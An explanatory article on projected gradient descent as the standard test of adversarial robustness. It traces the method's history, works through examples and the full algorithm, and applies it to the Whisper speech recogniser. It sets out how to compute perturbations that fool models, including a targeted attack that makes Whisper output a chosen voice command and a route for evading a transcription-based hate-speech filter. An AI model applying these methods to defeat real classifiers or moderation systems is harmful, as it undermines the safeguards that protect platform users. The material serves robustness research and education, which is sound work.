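# Projected gradient descent as the standard attack for testing robustness, and its use against speech recognition models

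## Adversarial examples, attacker access and perturbation limits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The change is called the perturbation, written δ. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes a perturbation by taking many small steps in the direction that increases the model's error, and after each step it brings the perturbation back within a fixed size limit. Researchers first used PGD mainly on image classifiers, where it became the usual test of how well a model withstands deliberate interference, and later applied it to speech recognition.

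A speech recogniser converts recorded speech to text. Most current ones are neural networks trained on many hours of recordings paired with transcripts. One of the best known is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 with public weights. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran the "base" version of Whisper on audiobook recordings and measured a word error rate of 3.4%. When they added very quiet noise computed with PGD, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, the rate rose to 80.4%. Random white noise had to be as loud as the speech to raise the rate by about as much, to 77.9%.

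Word error rate (WER) compares the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and counts the edits that separate them:

WER = 100 × (insertions + substitutions + deletions) / (words in the correct transcript)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a 13-word telephone utterance in which the recogniser substituted six words, inserted three and dropped one, for a WER of 10/13, or 76.9%. Substitutions and deletions together can never outnumber the words in the correct transcript, but there is no limit on insertions, so WER can exceed 100%. If someone says "stop the car" and the output is "stop the car the car the car", there are four insertions over three words, a WER of 133%. WER also doesn't show what kind of wrong text the recogniser produced. *TransferBreaker* (2026) gives the example of a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes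 late, which an attacked Whisper model turned into a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching, a fluent transcript with nothing in it to warn a reader of the error.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how quiet the perturbation is next to the speech. With x for the recording and ‖·‖₂ for the overall size of a signal (defined below),

SNR = 20·log10(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

in decibels. Speech of size 10 with a perturbation of size 0.1 gives 20·log10(100) = 40 dB. Equal sizes give 0 dB, every further 20 dB makes the noise ten times smaller, and a higher figure always means quieter noise. So the PGD noise in the Whisper experiment did slightly more harm than white noise a hundred times its size.

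### The loss and its gradient

The quiet noise works because the attacker computes it from the model. The computation starts with the loss function, which measures how badly the model does on one input as a single number. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write it as L(θ, x, y), where θ is the model's weights, x is the input and y is the correct answer. The usual loss function is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

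In training, the developer holds the data fixed and asks how the loss changes when the weights change. The answer is the gradient with respect to θ, and each training step moves the weights so as to lower the loss. An attacker turns this round. The weights stay as they are, and the attacker takes the gradient with respect to x, written ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry for every number in the input. For audio at 16,000 samples per second, a ten-second clip has 160,000 entries. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one sample moved up a little, and a negative entry means that the attacker should move the sample down instead. For small perturbations,

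L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓL · δ

where the dot product multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of δ and adds up the results. Backpropagation, the same procedure that developers use in training, delivers all 160,000 entries in a single backward pass through the network.

Small changes to many input coordinates can add up to a large change in a model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear model, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε. To increase the output as much as possible, the attacker raises each coordinate by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative. If there are n coordinates and the weights have average magnitude m, the output grows by εmn. For the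 ten-second clip, with an average weight of 0.1 and a change of 0.001 per sample, each sample adds an average of 0.0001 to the output, and all 160,000 samples together add 16. With ε and m fixed, the change in the output grows in proportion to the length of the input.

For a truly linear model this is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate to 99%, though people could still read the digits. They also argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to it for the same attack to work, because designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly to make training easy. This is one of several hypotheses about the cause. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, mentions another, that image models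 may rely on features that do not match human perception. The attack does not depend on which explanation is right, since it needs only a gradient that points in a useful direction.

### Norms and budgets

If a perturbation could be any size, an attacker could replace the whole recording, which would not test the model's robustness. Tests therefore set a maximum perturbation size, called the budget ε, and a norm to measure it.

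The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") of a perturbation is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. For δ = (0.003, −0.004, 0) it is 0.004. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector, the square root of the sum of the squares, which for the same δ is √(0.000009 + 0.000016) = 0.005. The two norms are close in this example but can differ greatly on a ten-second clip of 160,000 samples. If every sample changes by 0.001, the L∞ norm is 0.001 and the L2 norm is 0.4. A click that changes a single sample by 0.4 has the same L2 norm, but its L∞ norm is 0.4, four hundred times larger. An L2 limit therefore lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in one sample, while an L∞ limit restricts each sample separately.

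With a norm and a budget in place, the attack becomes a well-defined problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Speech researchers often state the perturbation budget as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which sets an L2 limit proportional to the L2 norm of the recording. At 40 dB, a recording with a norm of 10 allows a perturbation with a norm of up to 0.1, and a recording with a norm of 5 allows up to 0.05.

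Neither norm measures what people notice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that shifting a whole image by one pixel produces a huge L2 distance but no visible difference, while a faint speckle on a smooth surface has a small norm but is easy to see. Similarly, delaying a recording by a millisecond changes every sample, but nobody could hear the difference. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm limits are a poor match for real threats, but argue that a model that fails against small-norm perturbations will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, although one that resists them may still be vulnerable to other attacks. That seems right, and it means we can generalize more safely from a failed test than from a passed one.

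### Random noise of the same size

Random noise can have the same norm as an adversarial perturbation and almost no effect. In the linear example, random noise moves each sample up or down by 0.001 regardless of the weights, so the contributions mostly cancel. If the weights are equal in magnitude, the remaining change is typically about εm√n, or 0.04 for the ten-second clip, compared with εmn, or 16, for the chosen signs.

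Let r be the L2 norm of the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer, and let d be the number of input coordinates. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that noise in a random direction must, with high probability, be about √d times r to change the answer, provided the boundary between the classes is not too sharply curved. They also showed that an attacker restricted to a random subspace of dimension m, but free to pick the worst direction inside it, needs a perturbation of about √(d/m) times r. If m is one per cent of d, this factor is only ten, so a perturbation can be mostly random and still be dangerous. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) found gaps of the same order, around √d, in a large image network.

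For a ten-second clip, √d is 400. The theorem does not strictly cover Whisper, which outputs transcripts rather than class labels, but the hundredfold gap that Olivier and Raj measured is within about a factor of four of √d.

Training on random noise gives a model little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with random changes of ±ε added to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise. Random testing is also likely to miss rare failures that an attacker can search for deliberately. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure.

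### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, so they can compute ∇ₓL directly. Standard PGD is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. NIST defines a white-box attacker as someone who also knows the training data, and uses "gray-box" for levels of access between white-box and black-box.

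An attacker without access to the model's internals can still estimate the gradient if the model returns probabilities, by changing one input coordinate at a time and querying the model to see how the loss changes. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that a single estimate for a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels takes 120,001 queries. The ten-second clip would take 160,001. More efficient search methods exist, and according to NIST, recent ones typically fool image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it works on the target.

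Researchers still prefer to test with white-box attacks because of a principle from cryptography that a defence should hold even when the adversary knows how it works. As Carlini and colleagues note, a defence that resists white-box attackers also resists black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that the scenario matters much in practice. To alter an image between the camera and the model, an intruder needs access to the data stream, and to use PGD the intruder also needs the weights. An intruder with that much access might as well change the output directly. This objection is fair for a sealed product with its own camera or microphone, but much weaker when the attacker supplies the file. Olivier and Raj give the example of a platform that transcribes uploads to filter out hateful speech. The uploader controls every sample of the recording, and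 if the platform runs Whisper, the uploader can download the weights for free.

Attackers also differ in what they are after. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so the attacker raises the loss on the correct transcript, as in the formula above. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen output. The attacker puts the desired text y′ in place of y and lowers the loss instead:

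minimise L(θ, x + δ, y′) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In speech recognition, untargeted and targeted goals differ greatly. An untargeted attack can succeed by making the model output gibberish, while Olivier and Raj's targeted attack counted as a success only if Whisper transcribed exactly "OK Google, browse to evil.com". WER against the correct transcript is a suitable measure for untargeted attacks, and the share of recordings that yield the exact target is suitable for targeted ones, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

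### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robustness tests of classifiers usually measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack finds working perturbations for 40 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 50%. Each of the remaining 50 images either has no adversarial example within the budget or has one that the attack missed. If a better attack finds perturbations for 15 more, the figure drops to 35%, although the model has not changed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. For speech recognition, word error rate (WER) counts errors, so the WER measured under attack is a lower bound on the worst WER possible within the budget.

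An attack can easily miss an adversarial example, because a neural network's loss, as a function of the input, has many separate peaks, and a method that climbs the gradient can stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues note that nobody can be certain that a given attack has found the most adversarial example. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) labels its robust accuracies as upper bounds, and for one classifier of handwritten digits, its attack gave a robust accuracy more than 22 percentage points below PGD's.

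Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, detect weak attacks without needing a stronger one, by planting adversarial examples and checking whether the attack finds one. They keep all of the defended network except its last layer. Around one test image they sample some points well inside the perturbation limit and some on its edge, and they train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If it separates them perfectly, every edge point is by construction an adversarial example for the new model. Then they run the attack from the original evaluation on this model. They also try about as many random points as the attack used queries, to check that the planted examples are not too easy to find by chance. If the attack finds no adversarial example in the new model, its failure on the original model is not evidence of robustness.

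Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed. Earlier published attacks had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks. Failing the test shows that the evidence for a defence is inadequate, though the defence itself may still be robust. Passing the test does not prove robustness, which requires a mathematical guarantee covering every perturbation in the budget. Some "certified" defences provide such a guarantee, but at robustness levels below what the best uncertified training reaches. By contrast, anyone can confirm that an attack succeeds by running the model on the altered input and checking the output.

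## From one gradient step to projected gradient descent, 2013–2017

The better an attack maximizes the loss within its perturbation budget, the closer the measured robust accuracy comes to the true one. Mathematicians had a general method for this kind of constrained optimization problem about fifty years before anyone used it against a classifier. PGD applies that method to a neural network's loss, and machine learning researchers arrived at it more than once.

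### Gradient projection in the 1960s

Ordinary gradient descent looks for the minimum of a function f by stepping repeatedly against its gradient. If the solution has to lie in some set Q, a step can end outside the set. Goldstein (1964), in *Convex programming in Hilbert space*, a note of two pages, proposed returning to the nearest point of Q after every step:

x_{k+1} = P_Q(x_k − a_k ∇f(x_k))

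Here a_k is the step size, and P_Q(z), the projection of z, is the point of Q closest to z in L2 distance. Levitin and Polyak published the same method in Moscow in *Constrained Minimization Methods* (1966). Bertsekas, in *On the Goldstein-Levitin-Polyak Gradient Projection Method* (1976), credits them with finding it independently.

Levitin and Polyak proved that f falls steadily if Q is closed, bounded and convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it) and the steps are short enough, given how quickly the gradient changes. If f is also convex (bowl-shaped), its value approaches the minimum, with an error after n steps of at most a constant divided by n. An attacker can't rely on this second guarantee, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks.

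The method is practical only if the projection is easy to compute. Bertsekas explains that it is easy when Q is a sphere or consists of an upper and a lower limit on each variable, whereas a general polyhedron requires solving a separate optimisation problem at every step. An L∞ budget sets such limits and an L2 budget is a sphere, so both projections are easy.

Bertsekas also valued the method for problems with many limits. Several other methods stop a step when a variable reaches a new limit and then choose another direction, which is very slow if a thousand variables end up at their limits. Gradient projection can move any number of variables to their limits in one step. This matters a great deal for audio, where the best perturbation against a linear model puts every sample of the clip at a limit.

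### Evasion attacks on malware detectors, 2013

In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013; the online copy dates from 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied how easily an attacker could get a malicious PDF file past a detector. The detector computes a score g(x) from the file's features and labels the file malicious if the score is zero or higher. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for the lowest score within a distance d_max of it.

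Biggio and colleagues' algorithm computes the gradient of the score, rescales it to length 1 and takes a fixed-size step in the opposite direction. If the new point is further than d_max from x⁰, the algorithm projects it back onto the boundary of the allowed region. It then repeats these steps. Apart from the random start, this is already PGD with an L2 step. They applied it to neural networks and to support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Earlier work on evasion had dealt only with linear classifiers and others with a similarly simple structure.

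The distance in this setting represents the attacker's effort, such as the number of words a spammer can alter before the message loses its meaning, and the change doesn't have to be imperceptible. Unlike with images, an attacker modifying a malicious PDF can only add content, because removing any may break the file.

Biggio and colleagues argued for pushing the score as low as possible instead of stopping just past the decision boundary, because a defender could catch borderline cases by moving the threshold slightly. The descent could also enter regions with no training data, where the score is unreliable. To prevent this, they added a term that favors similarity to known legitimate files, though it led to larger changes to the malicious file. Standard PGD has no such term, but a small enough budget limits how far the descent can move from a real image or recording.

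Their original attack handled two classes. In their retrospective *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe the extension to many classes, with "error-generic" and "error-specific" versions that correspond to untargeted and targeted attacks.

### One full-size step: FGSM

Image researchers came to gradient attacks by a different route. Szegedy and colleagues had found adversarial examples for neural networks with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method. It found them reliably, but it was too slow for anyone who wanted to generate new examples throughout training. For that purpose Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014:

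x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces every positive entry of the gradient with +1 and every negative entry with −1. The formula follows from the linear approximation of the loss, in which a small perturbation δ raises the loss by about g · δ, where g = ∇ₓL. An L∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise each term of the dot product separately. The maximum of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, at δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). A coordinate with a tiny gradient therefore moves as far as one with a huge gradient.

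Under an L2 budget the coordinates do compete. The dot product equals ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ · cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two vectors, and it is largest when δ points the same way as g and has the full length ε:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

For the gradient g = (3, −4), the L∞ step is ε·(1, −1) and the L2 step is ε·(0.6, −0.8). In optimisation, each is called the direction of steepest ascent for its norm. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), gives one rule for both, which is to choose the allowed step that has the largest dot product with the gradient. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), another group proposed the L2 version of the single step, and a different team called it the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

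FGSM is exact for a linear model, such as the one for handwritten 3s and 7s. For a neural network, the gradient at x describes the loss only near x, and a full-size step may go well beyond that region. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested one-step attacks on Inception v3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes. One attack, a variant of FGSM, aimed for the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. It cut accuracy from 78.4% to 27.2% when it could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. With a limit of 16, accuracy was slightly higher, at 29.5%. The larger limit allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so a perfect attack could never do worse with it, and the increase must come from the attack overshooting.

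### Many small steps: the basic iterative method

The obvious remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and continue. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the "basic iterative method", in a study that was mainly about whether adversarial images still work after someone prints and photographs them. The attack starts at the original image, x⁰ = x, and repeats

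xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Clip forces each pixel back to within ε of its original value. They moved each pixel by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale at every step and took whichever was smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. This comes to 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 steps for a budget of 16, enough to reach the edge of the budget with a few steps left over.

Kurakin's group presented clipping as a practical way to keep the image within the limit and did not describe it as a projection. It is one all the same. The squared L2 distance between two points is a sum with one term per coordinate, so the nearest point that satisfies separate limits is the one that is nearest in each coordinate. For the perturbation δ, this gives

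L∞ projection: replace each δᵢ with max(−ε, min(ε, δᵢ))

An L2 budget needs a different operation. The nearest point of a ball to a point outside it lies on the straight line to the centre, so the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor and keeps its direction:

L2 projection: replace δ with δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

If the perturbation is already inside the budget, the factor is 1 and nothing changes.

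The altered input must also stay within the valid range, which is 0 to 255 for pixels and usually −1 to 1 for audio samples. With an L∞ budget, this only tightens some of the limits, so a single clip enforces both requirements, as in Kurakin and colleagues' formula. With an L2 budget, the usual approach is to rescale δ first and then clip the altered input to the valid range. Clipping can only move a coordinate closer to its original value, so the perturbation stays within the budget, although the result may not be the nearest point that meets both requirements.

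Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version, which lowers the loss on the least likely class instead of raising the loss on the correct one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, with a budget of 16, the normally trained network was 25.9% accurate under the basic iterative method but only 0.7% accurate under the least-likely-class version. Both attacks searched the same set of perturbations on the same type of model, so anyone who had run only the first would have badly overestimated the model's robustness.

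A second experiment in that paper did more to discredit one-step attacks as tests. Kurakin and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which the developer makes new adversarial examples throughout training and trains the model on them. They used one-step examples because these take little computation to make. The resulting network looked almost immune to one-step attacks. Its accuracy was 74.5% at a budget of 8, compared with about 77.6% on unaltered images. But the iterative least-likely-class attack reduced its accuracy to 3.0% at the same budget.

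Networks trained on FGSM examples sometimes classified FGSM images more accurately than the originals. Kurakin and colleagues called this "label leaking". FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation. They believed the perturbation is so simple and predictable that the network learns to recognise it and infer the correct label from it. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose perturbations vary more.

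### A worked example

Two input coordinates are enough to show why a full-size step overshoots. Suppose that the loss is

L(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 20(x₂ − 0.53)²

and that the original input is (0.50, 0.50), with an L∞ budget of 0.10. Both coordinates may then range from 0.40 to 0.60. The loss rises steadily with x₁, but in x₂ it has a narrow ridge at 0.53. It starts at 0.50 − 20 × 0.0009 = 0.482, and its highest value within the budget is 0.600, at (0.60, 0.53).

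The gradient is (1, −40(x₂ − 0.53)), which equals (1, 1.2) at the starting point. Both entries are positive, so FGSM adds 0.10 to both coordinates and lands on (0.60, 0.60). The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.10 × (1 + 1.2) = 0.22. The loss actually rises by only 0.02, to 0.502, because the step carries x₂ across the ridge and far down the other side.

Three steps of 0.04, with clipping after each, go as follows:

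| Step | Gradient | Signs | Before clipping | After clipping | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 1.2) | (+, +) | (0.54, 0.54) | (0.54, 0.54) | 0.538 |
| 2 | (1, −0.4) | (+, −) | (0.58, 0.50) | (0.58, 0.50) | 0.562 |
| 3 | (1, 1.2) | (+, +) | (0.62, 0.54) | (0.60, 0.54) | 0.598 |

After the first step, x₂ has crossed the ridge, so the second entry of the gradient turns negative and the attack moves x₂ back down. FGSM computes only one gradient, so it cannot make this correction. In the third step, x₁ would reach 0.62, which is outside the budget, so clipping returns it to 0.60 without affecting x₂. The final loss of 0.598 is almost the maximum.

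A fourth step of the same size would lower the loss to 0.582. The gradient at (0.60, 0.54) is (1, −0.4), so x₂ would fall back to 0.50, while clipping would keep x₁ at its limit. A sign step has the same length however small the gradient is, so repeated steps jump back and forth near a peak. To avoid losing progress, an attacker can keep the best point found so far or take shorter steps. Here a step of 0.01 from (0.60, 0.54) would land exactly on the maximum. Later variants such as Auto-PGD shorten the steps automatically.

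With an L2 budget of 0.10 and normalised gradient steps of 0.04, three steps from the same starting point give a perturbation of about (0.1056, 0.0303). Its length is 0.1098, which exceeds the budget, so the projection multiplies both coordinates by 0.910. The attack ends near (0.596, 0.528) with a loss of 0.596. Clipping would have reduced only x₁, the one coordinate that had moved by more than 0.10.

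### The random start and the name

Mądry and colleagues used the iterative attack in 2017 as part of a larger argument that treats robust training as a contest between an attacker who maximises the loss and a developer who minimises it. They did not present the update as new. They describe the multi-step form of FGSM as "essentially projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative loss function" and cite Kurakin's *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* for it. That paper refers to Kurakin's earlier *Adversarial examples in the physical world* for details, so the earlier paper deserves the credit within the neural network literature. Mądry and colleagues do not cite Biggio's 2013 attack. Both of Kurakin's papers do, but as evidence that classifiers are vulnerable and not as a source for the method.

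Mądry and colleagues changed the attack's starting point from the original image to a random point within the budget, and they repeated the attack from many such points. They credit *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) with the earlier use of random perturbation in one-step attacks. That paper also describes the iterative attack as a projection onto the L∞ ball, so this description was in use before Mądry's group popularized the name "projected gradient descent".

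A random start makes it useful to run the attack more than once. The basic iterative method contains no randomness, so a second run on the same model and image would normally find the same perturbation. Runs from different starting points can reach different local maxima of the loss. If each run independently has a 20% chance of finding an adversarial example for some image, the chance that at least one of 20 runs succeeds is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The random start alone does little to fool the model, since it is only random noise of the permitted size.

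In the 2018 lecture notes, Mądry uses the name PGD for a version that starts at the original input, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether an attack used a random start. Other papers call the same update I-FGSM or FGSMᵏ, and *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) calls the version from Mądry's group "noisy" PGD.

The word "descent" is confusing for an attack that raises the loss. Optimisation theory conventionally states problems as minimisation, so maximising L becomes minimising −L. A descent step on −L subtracts its gradient, which is the same as adding the gradient of L. The word is literal for Biggio's attack, which lowered the detector's score, and for targeted attacks, which lower the loss on the chosen output.

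The word "gradient" is also loose, since the L∞ version uses only the gradient's signs. Levitin and Polyak remarked that methods which follow a direction merely close to the gradient work without constraints but do not generally carry over to constrained problems. Under an L∞ budget, using the signs works apart from the jumping near a peak, because each coordinate moves uphill and stops at its own limit. Combining sign steps with an L2 projection, however, is a mistake. For a linear loss with gradient (1, 0.1), this pulls the perturbation towards equal changes in both coordinates, where the loss rises by 0.78ε, compared with 1.005ε for the correct L2 step.

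### The full algorithm and its cost

For one input x with correct answer y, the attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps K and a number of runs R. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a random δ within the budget. For L∞, draw each coordinate uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Run the model on x + δ, compute the loss, and backpropagate to get the gradient g with respect to the input.
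3. Add α·sign(g) to δ for an L∞ budget, or α·g/‖g‖₂ for an L2 budget.
4. Project δ back into the budget, and clip x + δ to the range of valid inputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K steps.
6. Start again from step 1 until there have been R runs, and keep the δ with the highest loss.

In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss on the desired output, subtracts the step instead of adding it, and keeps the δ with the lowest loss. In a robustness test, a model counts as robust on an input only if every run of the attack fails.

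Starting from the original input, K steps of size α can reach the edge of an L∞ budget of ε only if Kα is at least ε, a condition that *Ensemble Adversarial Training* states explicitly. A random start can lie close to one limit while the best point lies at the opposite one, nearly 2ε away. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01. The total of 0.4 is more than enough to reach a limit from the original input but not to cross the full range of 0.6. On small colour photographs, with a budget of 8 out of 255, they used 7 steps of 2 in training and 20 in their hardest test. They preferred sign steps because each one moves a coordinate by exactly α, whatever the size of the gradient, which makes the step size easier to choose.

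Each step takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. An attack with R runs of K steps therefore needs K × R of each, plus one forward pass per run to check the final point. FGSM needs only one of each, plus a forward pass to check the result. In their most thorough test on handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 20 runs of 100 steps, or 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes per image, not counting the final checks. The 10,000 images in the standard test set would require 20 million of each.

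During training, the attack has to be run again every time the model sees an example. To limit the computation, Mądry and colleagues used only one run each time, since the image would get a new random start the next time it came up. A seven-step attack still takes seven forward and backward passes to make the adversarial example, and updating the weights takes one more of each, for about eight times the computation of ordinary training. When *Adversarial Logit Pairing* first scaled PGD training up to ImageNet, it spread the work over 53 machines, three of them as backups.

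## Why it became the standard test of robustness, from 2017

Mądry and colleagues accepted training that took eight times as much computation because they wanted networks that would resist every attack within a perturbation budget, including attacks not yet invented. Most earlier defences targeted particular known attacks, and their designers could not say which other attacks they would stop. The group's argument for a broader guarantee also made PGD the usual test of robustness.

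### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise ρ(θ) over all θ, where ρ(θ) = E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

E stands for the average over examples (x, y). The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the developer's. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied them from the late 1930s. FGSM is a crude way to solve the inner problem, PGD is a better way, and adversarial training is an attempt to solve the whole problem.

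With cross-entropy, a loss below ln 2, about 0.69, means that the model gives the correct class a probability above one half and so classifies the image correctly. If the highest loss within the perturbation budget is below ln 2 for an image, no perturbation within that budget can make the model misclassify it, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Suppose a classifier with weights 3 and −1 answers "yes" when its score is positive, and it gives a score of 0.5 to an input whose correct answer is "yes". An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 lowers the score most by decreasing the first coordinate and increasing the second by 0.1 each, which reduces the score by 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. The score is still 0.1, so the classifier is provably safe on this input at that budget. With a budget of 0.2, the score falls to −0.3 and the answer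 changes to "no". Deep networks have no such formula, so PGD has to estimate the maximum.

The developer also needs the gradient of ρ with respect to the weights, but the maximum inside ρ makes it less obvious how to compute. Under Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, the developer can find the worst δ, hold it fixed, and take the ordinary gradient of the loss at x + δ. A small step against that gradient lowers ρ, so in practice the developer trains as usual on adversarial examples. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but common network components put kinks in the loss and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiment, and in their training runs the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

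### A hundred thousand restarts

All of this depends on PGD getting close to the inner maximum. The loss has many separate peaks, and earlier researchers had concluded that finding the maximum was intractable and used the linear approximation behind FGSM instead. To check how much the peaks differ, Mądry and colleagues used two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

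For five images from each dataset, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. This happened with both normally and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

The peaks were far apart, typically about as far as two random points within the budget. For a digit of 784 pixels with ε = 0.3, that is an L2 distance of about 6.9, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values. On the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the runs had reached different peaks of nearly the same height.

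Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find inputs with a much higher loss than PGD does. Their paper describes PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary. If the conjecture is true, a network that resists PGD resists all first-order attacks, and a tester can run one attack instead of dozens.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) conjectured that a network robust to projected gradient descent would also be robust to other attacks that use only gradients. It compared this limit on the attacker with the one in cryptography, which usually assumes an attacker restricted to polynomial-time computations. The paper considered the gradient limit natural because first-order methods solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning. I think the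 comparison makes the conjecture look stronger than it is, because polynomial time covers every efficient method, while the gradient limit excludes several that a real attacker could use.

### What adversarial training achieved

The MNIST network was 99.2% accurate after normal training, and FGSM with a budget of 0.3 cut that to 6.4%. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks. The Carlini–Wagner loss in the fifth row replaces cross-entropy with the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class.

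| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 out of 255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, one run with the training settings | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest version tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 runs) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| PGD on a separately trained copy | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 runs) | 64.2% (7 steps) |

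The MNIST figures were far better than any earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the network still got more than half of the attacked images wrong, which Mądry and colleagues called "far from satisfactory". It was also less accurate on clean photographs than the same architecture after normal training, which reached 95.2%.

No other attack in the paper's tests lowered accuracy more than the strongest version of PGD, as the conjecture predicts. This is fairly weak support, because several of the alternatives were themselves PGD with a different loss or a different source network. The MNIST results also show that restarts matter even when the runs reach similar losses, since similar losses can still fall on either side of the point where the model's answer changes. At 40 steps, going from one run to 20 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so for 2.8% of the images the first run failed and a later one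 succeeded.

Training on PGD examples also required a larger network than ordinary training did. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network and kept doubling its size. Small networks that could learn the digits with ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained on PGD examples. A robust classifier has to keep a whole box around each image on the correct side of its decision boundary, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers ten times wider.

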